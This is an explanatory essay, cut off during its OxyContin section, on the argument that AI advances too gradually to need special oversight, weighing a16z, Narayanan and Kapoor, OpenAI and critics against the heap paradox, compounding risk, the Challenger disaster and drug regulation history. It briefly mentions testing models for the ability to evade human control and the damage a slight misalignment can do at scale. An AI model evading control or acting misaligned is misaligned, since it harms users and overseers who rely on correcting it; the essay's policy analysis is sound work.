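# The argument that AI advances too gradually to need special oversight, and how similar arguments fared in drugs, finance and chemicals

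## What is the continuity argument, and who makes it about AI?

The continuity argument is that governments don't need special rules for a new version of a technology if it differs little from the version before it, which needed none. Companies and regulators have reasoned this way about medicines, financial products and industrial chemicals, sometimes correctly and sometimes with serious harm as a result. Investors, AI developers, academics and the US government have applied all or part of the argument to AI.

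The AI debate centres on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers train a model by having computers repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers inside it until it performs well on a huge body of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It measures what went into a model. To find out what the model can do, developers run capability tests, in which they give it tasks such as finding flaws in software and score the results. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) that it often starts by describing how someone might do harm, then tests for the abilities that harm would require, during training and after release.

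General law, such as a ban on impersonating a bank, applies to everybody, whatever tools they use. It includes the law of fraud, negligence, consumer protection and civil rights. Special oversight means duties or powers that a government creates for one technology on top of general law, such as a duty on developers of large AI models to test them for dangerous abilities and report the results.

With those terms, the argument runs as follows:

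1. The next model will differ only slightly from the current one.
2. The current model and its predecessors did without special oversight, and general law and ordinary adjustment coped.
3. If a model needs no special oversight, a model only slightly different from it needs none.
4. Therefore the next model needs no special oversight.

Once the next model is in use, it becomes the current one, and anyone can repeat the argument. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which has the same form as the ancient heap paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

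Hardly anyone states the argument this plainly. Instead, people give different reasons to believe premise 3. Some hold that existing law already covers whatever the next model makes possible. Others hold that society adapted to the last advance and so can adapt to this one. AI developers tend to say that small steps let everyone watch and correct as they go. Different facts would refute each of these reasons, so they need separate treatment.

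### Existing law already covers the next step

The plainest statement comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, wrote that "there are no exceptions in the law for AI". If somebody attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and lawmakers do not write a separate code for making hammers. Perault also appeals to history. American lawmakers put no duties on the technical protocols beneath the internet, the web and email, and held people and companies to account for what they did with them. On this view a better model changes little of legal substance, because fraud committed with it is still fraud. Enforcement may have to grow, since prosecutors will need technical training and agencies will need to share information. Duties on model-building, by contrast, would fall hardest on startups that cannot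 spare dozens of lawyers. (a16z invests in startups.)

Martin Casado, also of a16z, appealed explicitly to continuity in remarks that Fortune (2024) reported. He was objecting to SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI developers liable for certain harms, and called such liability "divergent from 30 to 40 years of policy". He worried that the law would break with the past while the technology had stayed much the same, though he allowed that such liability might still be worth introducing for AI.

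By March 2026 much of this was the US government's stated position. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to work through existing regulators and industry-led standards. It would let states enforce generally applicable laws against AI developers and users, but not regulate AI development or unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. The White House did want AI-specific duties to protect children, including age checks and features that reduce the risk of self-harm, so even it did not seem to consider existing law sufficient for everything.

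The hammer example favours the argument. Governments do regulate how companies make aircraft and medicines, because preventing a plane crash is better than securing a conviction or damages afterwards. General law works best when the harm is limited, a court can find out who caused it, and the prospect of punishment deters. It works much less well for accidents with no offender or losses too large for anyone to compensate.

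The firm itself partly accepts this. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* asks that any new law on AI harms address only "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds to what was there already. But it also suggests that a federal office could test models for usefulness in chemical, biological or nuclear attacks and for the ability to evade human control, and it proposes that developers of the more powerful models publish basic facts about them. The firm maintains that AI adds no net risk in cybersecurity because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. That is an empirical claim, and somebody has to keep measuring the balance between the two for it to be worth much.

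### Society absorbed the last step, so it can absorb this one

The fullest academic case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the phrase to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They stress continuity with the past in both AI's effects on society and the role of institutions.

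Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, such as the large language model, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to work differently, which is slow. Methods may improve suddenly, but this matters less than it seems, they argue, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, which takes decades. Electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around the production line. One survey found that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In areas such as criminal risk prediction, institutions still rely mostly on statistical techniques that are decades old. Most high-risk sectors also already have heavy regulation that applies with or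 without AI. So there should be time to adapt, and where new high-stakes uses do appear, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "we can and must regulate them".

In an exchange in May 2026, the journalist Thompson (2026) questioned the argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He granted that the "normal" view fits much of the evidence, such as average economic growth, US unemployment under 5%, and more work even for radiologists. But he asked what would follow if AI systems began to build their own successors. Cars changed the world, he remarked, but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He also worried about emergent risk, where a model turns out to have dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee. He thought this could justify "extraordinary" rules to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

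Kapoor and Narayanan answered in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, using the search for software flaws as their main example. Security engineers have long used fuzzers, which feed programs malformed input until something breaks, and symbolic execution engines, which work out mathematically what input would make a program fail. These tools were "superhuman" for years, in that no unaided person could search on that scale. Anyone could download them free, and governments did not restrict them. Defenders adopted them, helped by their fuller access to the systems being tested, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether the further improvement from language models calls for anything extraordinary if society has "already absorbed the transition to such tools".

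The fuzzing example shows that superhuman ability at a dangerous task need not end in disaster, but it may not extend as well to exploiting the flaws that are found. A fuzzer typically produces a crash, and a skilled person must then judge whether the crash is exploitable and write the attack. A model that can also do this work may find only modestly more flaws but greatly increase the number of people able to exploit them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier transition was rough, that fifteen-year-olds brought down leading e-commerce sites, and that government action could plausibly have reduced the damage. They think AI might upset the balance between attack and defence again.

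They are also precise about what they oppose. An intervention is extraordinary, on their definition, to the extent that it has these features:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of anticipated harm when nobody has yet demonstrated any.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that others misuse.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

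The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on the scale. Licences for releasing models and restrictions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, rank highest. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear controls could work because weapons depend on enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such physical bottleneck and freely available models trail the best ones by only months. They say restrictions would therefore gain little time and would have to keep tightening, and they cite the American controls on encryption software, which the courts and the executive eventually rolled back. The warning that one restriction will lead to another, until the state decides what researchers may publish, is itself an argument from small steps.

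Kapoor and Narayanan support some rules. They want heavy investment in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They also support transparency requirements, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, and the 2025 essay adds whistleblower protections and mandatory reports of adverse events. A transparency requirement written for AI developers is special oversight, though hardly an extraordinary intervention, so they do not accept the conclusion of the numbered argument as it stands. They defend the narrower claim that the next model is not a sufficient reason for licences and bans. A review on Jotwell, a site that discusses new legal scholarship, notes that their case does not extend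 to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

Their critics dispute both the claim that adoption is slow and the conclusions drawn from it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, disputes that adopters are cautious. Hospitals may take years to buy a prediction tool, but a study found 76% of doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and the group believes this mostly bypassed the institutions. Some of the disagreement is about how to measure adoption, since a doctor who asks one question a week counts as a user but spends very little working time on it. The more serious objection is that AI companies adopt their own newest models at once, with little regulation to slow them. If those models speed up AI research, the caution of hospitals offers no protection.

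The two camps agree that AI advances gradually. AI Futures Project forecasters say that their model contains no discontinuities, only curves that rise very fast. They observe that every point on the face of Mount Everest is close in height to its neighbours, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it". Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect automation of AI research to increase gradually. The camps disagree about how steep the rise will be, which premise 1 of the argument does not address because it covers only the size of a single step.

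Another objection accepts that AI is spreading slowly. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls it a non sequitur to go from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies". Slow adoption reflects how institutions behave, and it would look the same whether the technology was ordinary or unprecedented. This is a little unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, because the continuity they claim is in social impact and institutions, but it seems right as a criticism of the general argument. Electricity's slow spread shows how long people had to respond to it, not that the same responses will work for AI. The blogger also argues that AI belongs in a new category because it emulates thought, where earlier tools only assisted it, but this claim is much less well supported than the objection.

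Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the 2026 reply that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. This matters more than either criticism, because it means that slow diffusion is reassuring about jobs but offers little reassurance about misuse. Their case on misuse depends instead on resilience, and by their own account the US federal government has mostly not done the work that resilience requires.

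The two camps also disagree about a directly testable prediction. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because people were already close to the limit of what anyone can know in advance. In its reply, the AI Futures Project saw no reason why that limit would be at the human level. It argued that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, and someone writing in 2010 at the level of the individual "superforecasters" whom Philip Tetlock had identified by their better results. It acknowledged that there may be little room left for improvement. The prediction matters because Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will be much easier to control if it never becomes meaningfully more capable than people working with its help.

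### Small steps let us watch and correct as we go

AI developers have themselves argued for gradual release. OpenAI used to imagine artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people across cognitive work, arriving at one sudden moment. In that case, it would be safer to treat current systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI gives the example of its early language model GPT-2, which it at first withheld for fear of misuse. In 2025 the company wrote that it now sees artificial general intelligence as one point in a series of systems, and that the way to make each system safe is to learn from the one before. Under this practice, which it calls iterative deployment, it releases a system, studies how people use and abuse it, and applies the lessons to the next. If progress is continuous, OpenAI argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

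Releasing AI models gradually has considerable advantages. Millions of users will find failures that no team of testers would have thought of. If each release is only a little more capable than the last, any surprises should be small enough for people to handle, and the public has time to change its habits and laws. If a company kept its models to itself for years and then released a very capable one, neither the company nor anyone else would have had practice handling smaller surprises.

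OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the idea a more popular form in June 2025. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes," and that technological progress looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" although it is one smooth curve. This describes well how people get used to change, but it is poor evidence of safety, because people would get used to the steps in much the same way even if the steps were adding up to something dangerous. Altman also acknowledges that a slight misalignment, meaning a mismatch between what a system does and what people want from it, can do great damage when hundreds of millions of people use the system, which is a problem for anyone who equates small steps with small harms.

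In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI concluded that most developers, and almost all uses of AI at "around today's capability levels", should face minimal regulatory burdens beyond existing law. Superintelligence, which it said might develop at a speed humanity has not seen before, would probably require close work with the executive branches of several countries. At the time, OpenAI's systems could do software tasks that take a person somewhat more than an hour, and the company expected them to do tasks that take days or weeks soon. But the recommendation sets no capability level at which the exemption ends, so each new model can be counted as "today's".

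OpenAI recognises that learning by release has limits. It says lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it may restrict a risky system to trusted users. It had already said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms came to outweigh the benefits. These are a company's promises about its own conduct. Iterative deployment is a case against special oversight only if one also assumes that the company monitoring its systems will be willing to stop when stopping is expensive.

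It is also unclear how reassuring the word "continuous" should be. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) complains that OpenAI leaves the word's meaning confusing. The complaint has some force, since OpenAI says in the same post that it expects transformative effects to begin within a few years, and that the world after AGI will probably differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the post tilted the company towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. That standard puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to wait, and much of the evidence about a new ability may only appear after release.

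## Does the conclusion follow from the premises?

The conclusion follows for a single step from one model to the next. Repeating the argument for each later model is a problem, because the same premises then prove that no model will ever need special oversight, however different it is from today's.

### The heap

One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't, and so on, so a million grains don't make a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for an argument of this kind. First, it needs a series of values on the dimension that decides whether a word applies, such as the number of grains. Second, neighbouring values must differ only slightly. Third, the word must be true of the first value and false of the last.

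The continuity argument meets the first two conditions, with successive models in place of the piles of wheat and "needs no special oversight" in place of "is not a heap". Whether it meets the third depends on who is arguing. OpenAI expects superintelligence to require close work with governments, so it accepts that the exemption ends somewhere in the series. Repeating the argument from one model to the next would extend the exemption to superintelligence, which the company rejects. Someone who thinks general law would suffice for any model faces no paradox, but that position doesn't depend on progress being gradual and would have to cover a sudden leap as well.

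The same reasoning also works in reverse. Nearly everyone would want oversight of a system that could design a pandemic virus for anybody who asked. If we remove its abilities a little at a time and hold that slight differences never matter, we must conclude that a spelling checker needs oversight too.

Philosophers disagree about what vagueness is, but most block the paradox by denying that the slight-difference premise is true at every step. Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson hold that "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover, so one particular grain does make the difference. Supervaluationists think our use of the word leaves the boundary open, and they count a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of fixing that boundary. Each way makes a different grain decisive, so it is true that some grain makes the difference, even though this isn't true of any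 particular grain. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2016) applies this to choices made in small increments, where it can be certain that some increment goes too far but indeterminate which one.

Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees. On a common version, each step in the argument is very nearly true, but the small shortfalls add up until the conclusion is false. Contextualists such as Diana Raffman look at how people judge. People always give two neighbouring piles the same verdict when they consider them together, but this does not justify a conclusion about a pile considered alone. Raffman adds that a speaker who finally says "heap" becomes inclined to reclassify the last few piles as heaps too, and so never notices having crossed a line. Critics reply that this explains the psychology of the paradox but does not address its logic. The psychology is still useful for understanding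 how regulators behave.

On any of these accounts, some models can need oversight and others not, even if each differs only slightly from the last. Epistemicism also implies that nobody can know which side of the unknown boundary a model is on if it is close, so confidence that a model doesn't need oversight yet is justified only when it is well short of the boundary.

### Drawing a line where nature has none

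Legal systems regularly face heap paradoxes. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, uses the example of a worn tyre. A tyre does not go bald by losing one molecule of rubber. Repeating that reasoning leads to the conclusion that no tyre ever goes bald, so nobody can be guilty of careless driving for using bald tyres. Legislators either avoid the problem by setting a minimum tread depth or prohibit careless driving in general and leave courts to decide what that includes. Unlike everyday talk about heaps, a legal system must give somebody authority to settle the dispute. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, described settling such disputes as a distinct duty of judges, even where the existing law does not determine the answer.

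In the tax case *Irwin v. Gavit* (1925), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called where to draw the line "the question in pretty much everything worth arguing in the law". He added that day and night are "only types". According to the reference entry *Holmes, Oliver Wendell, Jr. (1841–1935)*, he saw that as two clear categories approach each other, the distinction becomes harder to trace, until someone fixes an arbitrary line for reasons of policy.

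Nobody suddenly becomes fit to vote at eighteen, and someone a day younger is hardly different. The same is true of any other age, so this is no reason to do without a voting age. A precise line produces some wrong results in cases close to it. A broad standard such as "careless" can avoid them, but people may then have to wait for a court to decide what they were allowed to do.

### How small steps add up

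Suppose that each version of a product raises the yearly risk of a serious accident by 5% over the previous version. After 50 such steps, the risk is about 11.5 times what it was at the start (1.05^50). A regulator who investigates only when the risk jumps by 10% in one step will never investigate, while one who compares each version with the original and investigates once the risk is 50% higher will do so at the ninth step.

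The 11.5-fold increase assumes that every step raises the risk and that the increases compound. If half of the 50 steps raise the risk by 5% and the other half lower it by 5%, the risk ends up about 6% below where it began. If each step adds 5% of the original risk rather than 5% of the current risk, the total after 50 steps is 3.5 times the original. Even after an 11.5-fold increase, a negligible risk may still be negligible. To know whether the accumulation is dangerous, somebody has to measure the starting risk and whether the steps raise or lower it.

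Harm can also arrive all at once, at a physical tipping point. Suppose that one of the next 100 steps will cause a loss of $10 billion, and nobody has any idea which. Each step then has a 1 in 100 chance of causing the loss, so its expected cost is $100 million. A step that brings benefits of $300 million is still worth taking, but one that brings $20 million is not. Someone relying on the continuity argument would approve even the $20 million step, because they would put the expected cost at zero.

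Here, each safe step raises the expected cost of the next one. If 60 of the 100 steps have passed safely, the loss must lie in the remaining 40, and the expected cost of the next step is $250 million. The expected cost also rises, though by less, for someone who began with even odds that there was a tipping point. Sixty safe steps reduce that person's estimate of the probability from 50% to about 29%. But that probability is now spread over 40 steps instead of 100, so the expected cost of the next step rises from $50 million to about $71 million.

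When every step runs the same unknown risk, as with repeated flights of an unchanged aircraft, each safe step is evidence that the risk is low. People who cite society's successful adaptation to earlier technology in effect treat successive AI models like those flights. Their critics think each model differs from the last in ways that affect the risk. If so, past safety is much weaker evidence.

### Does a single step matter?

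Moral philosophers have long disagreed about harms that many people cause together, when no one person's contribution seems to make a difference. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) defends judging each contribution by its expected harm, using the example of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases don't trigger an order, but a customer who does not know the running total has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, which comes to one chicken on average. This average is the same for any crate size, because the chance of triggering an order falls in proportion to the size of the order.

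Kagan allows an exception. If you knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens today, you would know that your purchase, the sixty-seventh, would not complete a crate. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, rejects the expected-harm approach as Kagan and others use it. According to the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2020), the objection is that people may learn enough about buffers in a supply chain to be confident that the tipping point is far off, in which case the average overstates the expected harm of one purchase. The post expresses doubt that people often know this much in practice. Engineers sometimes do. If they have tested a bridge to forty tonnes, they know that a ten-tonne lorry won't endanger it. But the test is what justifies their confidence, and it would do so equally if the previous lorry had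 weighed one tonne.

Harder cases involve harms that nobody can feel. Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom turns the dial on an electric shock machine up by one notch. The victim cannot feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings, but by the last one he is in agony. Parfit suggested that an act which harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, finds this incomplete because it doesn't explain why a turn of the dial that made no difference counts as part of the set that did the harm.

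Kagan denies that the case is possible as described. If we ask the victim at each setting whether he is in pain, he will say no at zero and yes at a thousand, so his answer must change somewhere, even if only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one. At least one turn therefore alters how he feels. He may not notice the change by comparing neighbouring settings directly, since 66 and 67 might seem identical to him even though 66 feels the same as zero and 67 does not.

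Nefsky has replied that there may be no precise tipping point. In a passage quoted by Philosophy, et cetera (2013), she suggests that a fish population might pass from healthy to doomed without any particular fish being the one too many. The blog answers that such harms could be graded, with each fish lost making recovery a little less likely. Gunnemyr (2024) argues in *Making a vague difference* that the leading theories of vagueness do imply a cut-off in every such case, as Kagan's argument requires. But the cut-off may be imperceptible, and passing it need not do any harm if only perceptible differences matter morally.

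A legislator can leave much of this puzzle unresolved. It concerns what reason one torturer has to leave the dial alone, but a government can make a rule for all thousand torturers, and the agony they cause together is reason enough to do so.

### How institutions slide

Organisations can know all this and still approve one small change after another. The economist Alfred Kahn described one cause in "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966), which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes. If a hundred consumers each make a small choice, the market adds the choices up into a large one, but it doesn't follow that those consumers "would have voted for that outcome". Kahn's example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers took the car, bus or plane when the weather was good and relied on the train when it wasn't. The railway could not survive on bad-weather travel alone,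 and it closed without any traveller having had to choose whether Ithaca should have a train.

In other cases people see the change but don't think it's worth a fight. The law professor Eugene Volokh calls this "small change tolerance" in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). Part of his explanation is that most people would rather not look extreme. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*, he imagines a neighbour who gives time and money to the fight over a ban on one type of rifle. Anyone who doesn't expect the ban to lead to broader laws will think the neighbour a bit extreme. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* explains how small changes can also build up in courts. Legal rules are often vague at the edges, so a judge can extend one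 slightly into the uncertain area, and the next judge can then start from the extended version.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing seven people. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. When boosters came back with damaged rings, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that a margin of safety remained, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Because they had accepted damage before, later damage looked normal to them, which Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. She concluded that the people involved had mostly followed their organisation's rules. They were experts who examined each step carefully, but their standard of what was normal shifted as evidence of damage accumulated.

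### When small steps are safe

None of this makes gradual change dangerous in itself. Most people would rather cross a frozen lake by testing the ice than by running, and they would be right. But testing the ice works only if certain things are true of the lake and of the person crossing it. For a technology there are four conditions:

1. People judge each step against a fixed baseline, and not only against the step before.
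2. They learn the effects of one step before they take the next.
3. They can reverse the harm if a step turns out badly.
4. Someone adds up the steps, including those that different people take, and can act on the total.

When all four hold, a regulator can work out how bad a mistake can get. Suppose the regulator will tolerate risk up to 1.5 times the original level and no step raises it by more than 5%. The first step to break the limit can take the risk to no more than 1.575 times the original. The regulator finds out before the next step and orders the product back to the earlier version. This version of the continuity argument is sound and supports releasing AI models gradually, but it requires much more than small steps.

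Without a fixed baseline, nothing limits the total increase in risk. A regulator who compares each 5% rise only with the previous level will approve every one, and after 50 rises the risk is 11.5 times the original. The engineers Vaughan studied had no fixed baseline, because they compared new damage with the damage they had accepted on earlier flights. OpenAI's proposed exemption for "today's" capability levels has none either. People may have good reason to change a baseline, but they should have to decide to do so openly, with the original figure in front of them.

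Slow feedback allows risk to overshoot. If the effects of each step take ten further steps to show, the risk can reach about 2.6 times the original before the regulator learns that it passed 1.5. If a harm takes five years to appear, a developer that releases a new model every four months will have released 15 more by then. Smaller steps do not help if they also come faster, because the overshoot depends on how much changes before the effects are detected.

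Reversibility matters most at a tipping point, where a small change in design causes a large change in harm and the 5% limit no longer applies. If people can recover nine-tenths of the $10 billion loss, the expected cost of each of the 100 steps falls from $100 million to $10 million. If they can recover nothing, prompt feedback doesn't reduce the loss from a step already taken. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, although customers who depend on it may make this difficult. It can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, and no one can bring back people killed in an accident.

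Adding up the effects of small steps matters because different parties often take them. Kagan imagines thousands of factories whose pollution spreads so widely that nobody ever breathes in more than one molecule from any one of them. Each owner could have a fixed baseline, excellent monitoring and a chimney that can be closed immediately, and honestly report no harm, while the combined pollution makes people ill. Somebody must know the total and be able to get the owners to change course. An existing regulator, an insurer or an industry body could do this, so the need for it does not by itself justify special oversight. But a developer's good record with its own products does not show whether the combined effects of many developers' products are harmful.

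Steps that fail some of these conditions may still turn out harmless, perhaps because the risks were always tiny or the technology stopped improving before it became dangerous. But people would then have been lucky, or would have had some other reason for confidence, such as a measured safety margin.

### When oversight grows by small steps

Opponents of regulation can use the same argument. If slight increases in risk can add up, so can slight increases in government power, and each new rule will also seem a modest extension of the last. Volokh's article is mostly about this danger. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that there was "no 'slippery slope'" towards a total ban on smoking in public places, because the concern was minors' access to cigarette machines. The official's commission later banned smoking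 in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The sequence alone does not prove that the first measure caused the second, and many people would welcome both, but it does show that an official's assurance about the next step is worth little.

One mechanism works without anyone changing their mind. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) considers a vote on whether to keep marijuana legal, ban it with light enforcement or ban it with harsh enforcement. Suppose 40% of voters want it legal, 25% want the light ban and 35% want the harsh one. The ban passes with 60%. But half of those who wanted marijuana legal dislike seeing people flout a law even more than they dislike the law itself, so they now support harsh enforcement, which wins with 55%. If the supporters of the light ban would have preferred keeping marijuana legal to a harsh ban,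 then 65% of voters would have rejected the final outcome in a straight choice between those two options at the start.

People who worry about accumulating risk should take this seriously, because "this rule is only slightly stricter than the last" is no better an argument than "this model is only slightly more capable". The four conditions apply to rules as well. Legislators can compare the whole burden with what it was before the first rule, check whether one rule has worked before adding another, set expiry dates, and assign someone to count what all the agencies together require. Reversibility somewhat favours early regulation, since a legislature can repeal a bad rule but cannot undo a death. Feedback is a reason against it, because the victims of an unsafe product can complain, whereas people who would have benefited from a product that regulation prevented will usually never know about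 it.

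## What happened when medicines and medical devices were accepted as small changes?

Drug and device makers often change one thing about a product, such as the liquid that carries a drug or the speed at which a tablet releases it. Most of these changes do no harm. Some that did serious harm in the United States reached the market in different ways. In 1937 the law did not require safety tests for new medicines. In 1995 officials reviewed a painkiller thoroughly but relied on similar drugs to judge how people might abuse it. Since 1976 the law has let most medical devices onto the market because they resemble earlier ones.

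### A known drug in a new solvent

Doctors had safely prescribed sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, for some time as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous, although medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. The company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide", starting in early September.

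To doctors, Elixir Sulfanilamide was a familiar medicine in a more convenient form. A journal note, *The Elixir Sulfanilamide-Massengill* (1937), reports that it was about 72% diethylene glycol, a solvent used in antifreeze, and 16% water by volume, with roughly 10% sulfanilamide by weight. Chemists at the American Medical Association gave rats, rabbits and dogs the pure solvent, the pure drug, the elixir and a copy they had mixed themselves. They concluded that the solvent had caused the deaths and that the drug had played no appreciable part.

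Patients were ill for one to three weeks, in severe pain, as their kidneys failed. Many were children with sore throats. In December 1937, Time's *Medicine* column reported 73 deaths directly due to the elixir and 20 more in which its role was uncertain. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (Akst) gives a later count of 105 deaths, 34 of them children.

The firm's owner, Samuel Massengill, said he had been supplying a legitimate professional demand and bore no responsibility. The local chamber of commerce defended him with a version of the continuity argument. It said the company had been in business for 40 years or more and had never before faced serious criticism of its products, but that good record was for other mixtures.

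The federal law of 1906 did not forbid the sale of dangerous drugs, but it did forbid false labelling. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one did not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seized the stock on that technicality, and Ballentine notes that it could not have done so if Massengill had used the word "solution". The later prosecution was slightly broader, and the official notice, National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, lists both adulteration and misbranding, but the court threw out some of the counts. Massengill pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $16,800. By October 1938, Time reported, victims' families had also collected more than $150,000 in damages, about $1,400 for each death. General law partly worked, because it punished the seller and compensated the bereaved, but it did nothing to make the firm test the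 solvent.

Congress responded with the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938). It defined a "new drug" as one with a composition that qualified experts do not generally recognise as safe for the use described on its label. A drug that experts came to recognise as safe through investigations still counted as new until people had used it "to a material extent or for a material time" outside those investigations. The maker of a new drug had to send the government its safety tests, a list of ingredients and a description of how it made the drug. It could start selling after 60 days unless the government refused or asked for more time.

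The legal definition of a new drug depends on composition, so a drug with a familiar active ingredient can still count as new. Under current regulations in the eCFR, the online federal code, a solvent, carrier or coating that is new to medicine can make the whole drug new. But Congress exempted drugs already on sale under the 1906 law if their labels kept the same claims about use, so nobody had to go back and test them.

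The elixir crossed a physical tipping point in a single step. It failed the condition of reversibility because no antidote existed. Feedback came fairly quickly, but by the time reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association on 11 October, the company had shipped the elixir all over the country. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search, and with others' help they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The remaining gallons, fewer than six, caused all the deaths. If Massengill had supplied a few patients first and waited a month, it would have learned that the elixir was deadly after far fewer deaths. A few simple animal tests would have shown the same thing without killing any patients.

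A rule about new products does not help when a factory uses the wrong ingredient in an old one. Only testing ingredients and batches catches that mistake. *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines* describes how more than 300 children in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia died in 2022 after taking cough syrups contaminated with diethylene glycol and a related chemical.

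### An old opioid in a slow-release tablet

OxyContin is harder to blame on a gap in the law, because it went through the review that Congress had created. Its active ingredient, oxycodone, is an opioid similar to morphine, and American doctors had prescribed it for decades. The manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, slowed the drug's release so that one tablet worked for up to 12 hours. Purdue already sold MS Contin, a slow-release morphine tablet. According to *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, a 2026 analysis of company documents, Purdue developed OxyContin because MS Contin's patents would expire and generic competitors would follow.

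The FDA approved OxyContin in December 1995 for moderate to severe pain. Purdue Pharma (2019) defended the approval by citing 24 studies involving more than 700 patients, when two good clinical trials would usually be enough. This is a reasonable defence of the evidence on pain relief, but trials in patients who swallow their tablets whole are little help in predicting how other people will use them.

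The FDA judged OxyContin's risk of abuse by comparing it with older opioids. Jenkins (2002), who headed the agency's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee that the FDA had thought OxyContin no more open to abuse than similar opioids already on sale, partly because one of them, MS Contin, had been on the market for years without significant reports of abuse. The FDA expected the new tablet to be abused less, since slow absorption would give no immediate rush. The original label said that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce" the drug's liability to abuse. *When Public Health Goes Wrong*, an article on errors by health authorities, finds that there was no evidence for this. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* reports that when OxyContin went on sale, it was already known that crushing a tablet could release 68% of the drug.

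It is unclear how much the FDA understood. Jenkins said the FDA knew that crushing and injecting a tablet could kill, and had put a warning on the label, but did not expect the practice to spread. GAO, Congress's auditing office, reported in December 2003 that the agency had not recognised that people could dissolve the drug in water and inject it. GAO also thought the label's warning against crushing, which is standard for such tablets, may have shown abusers how to misuse the drug.

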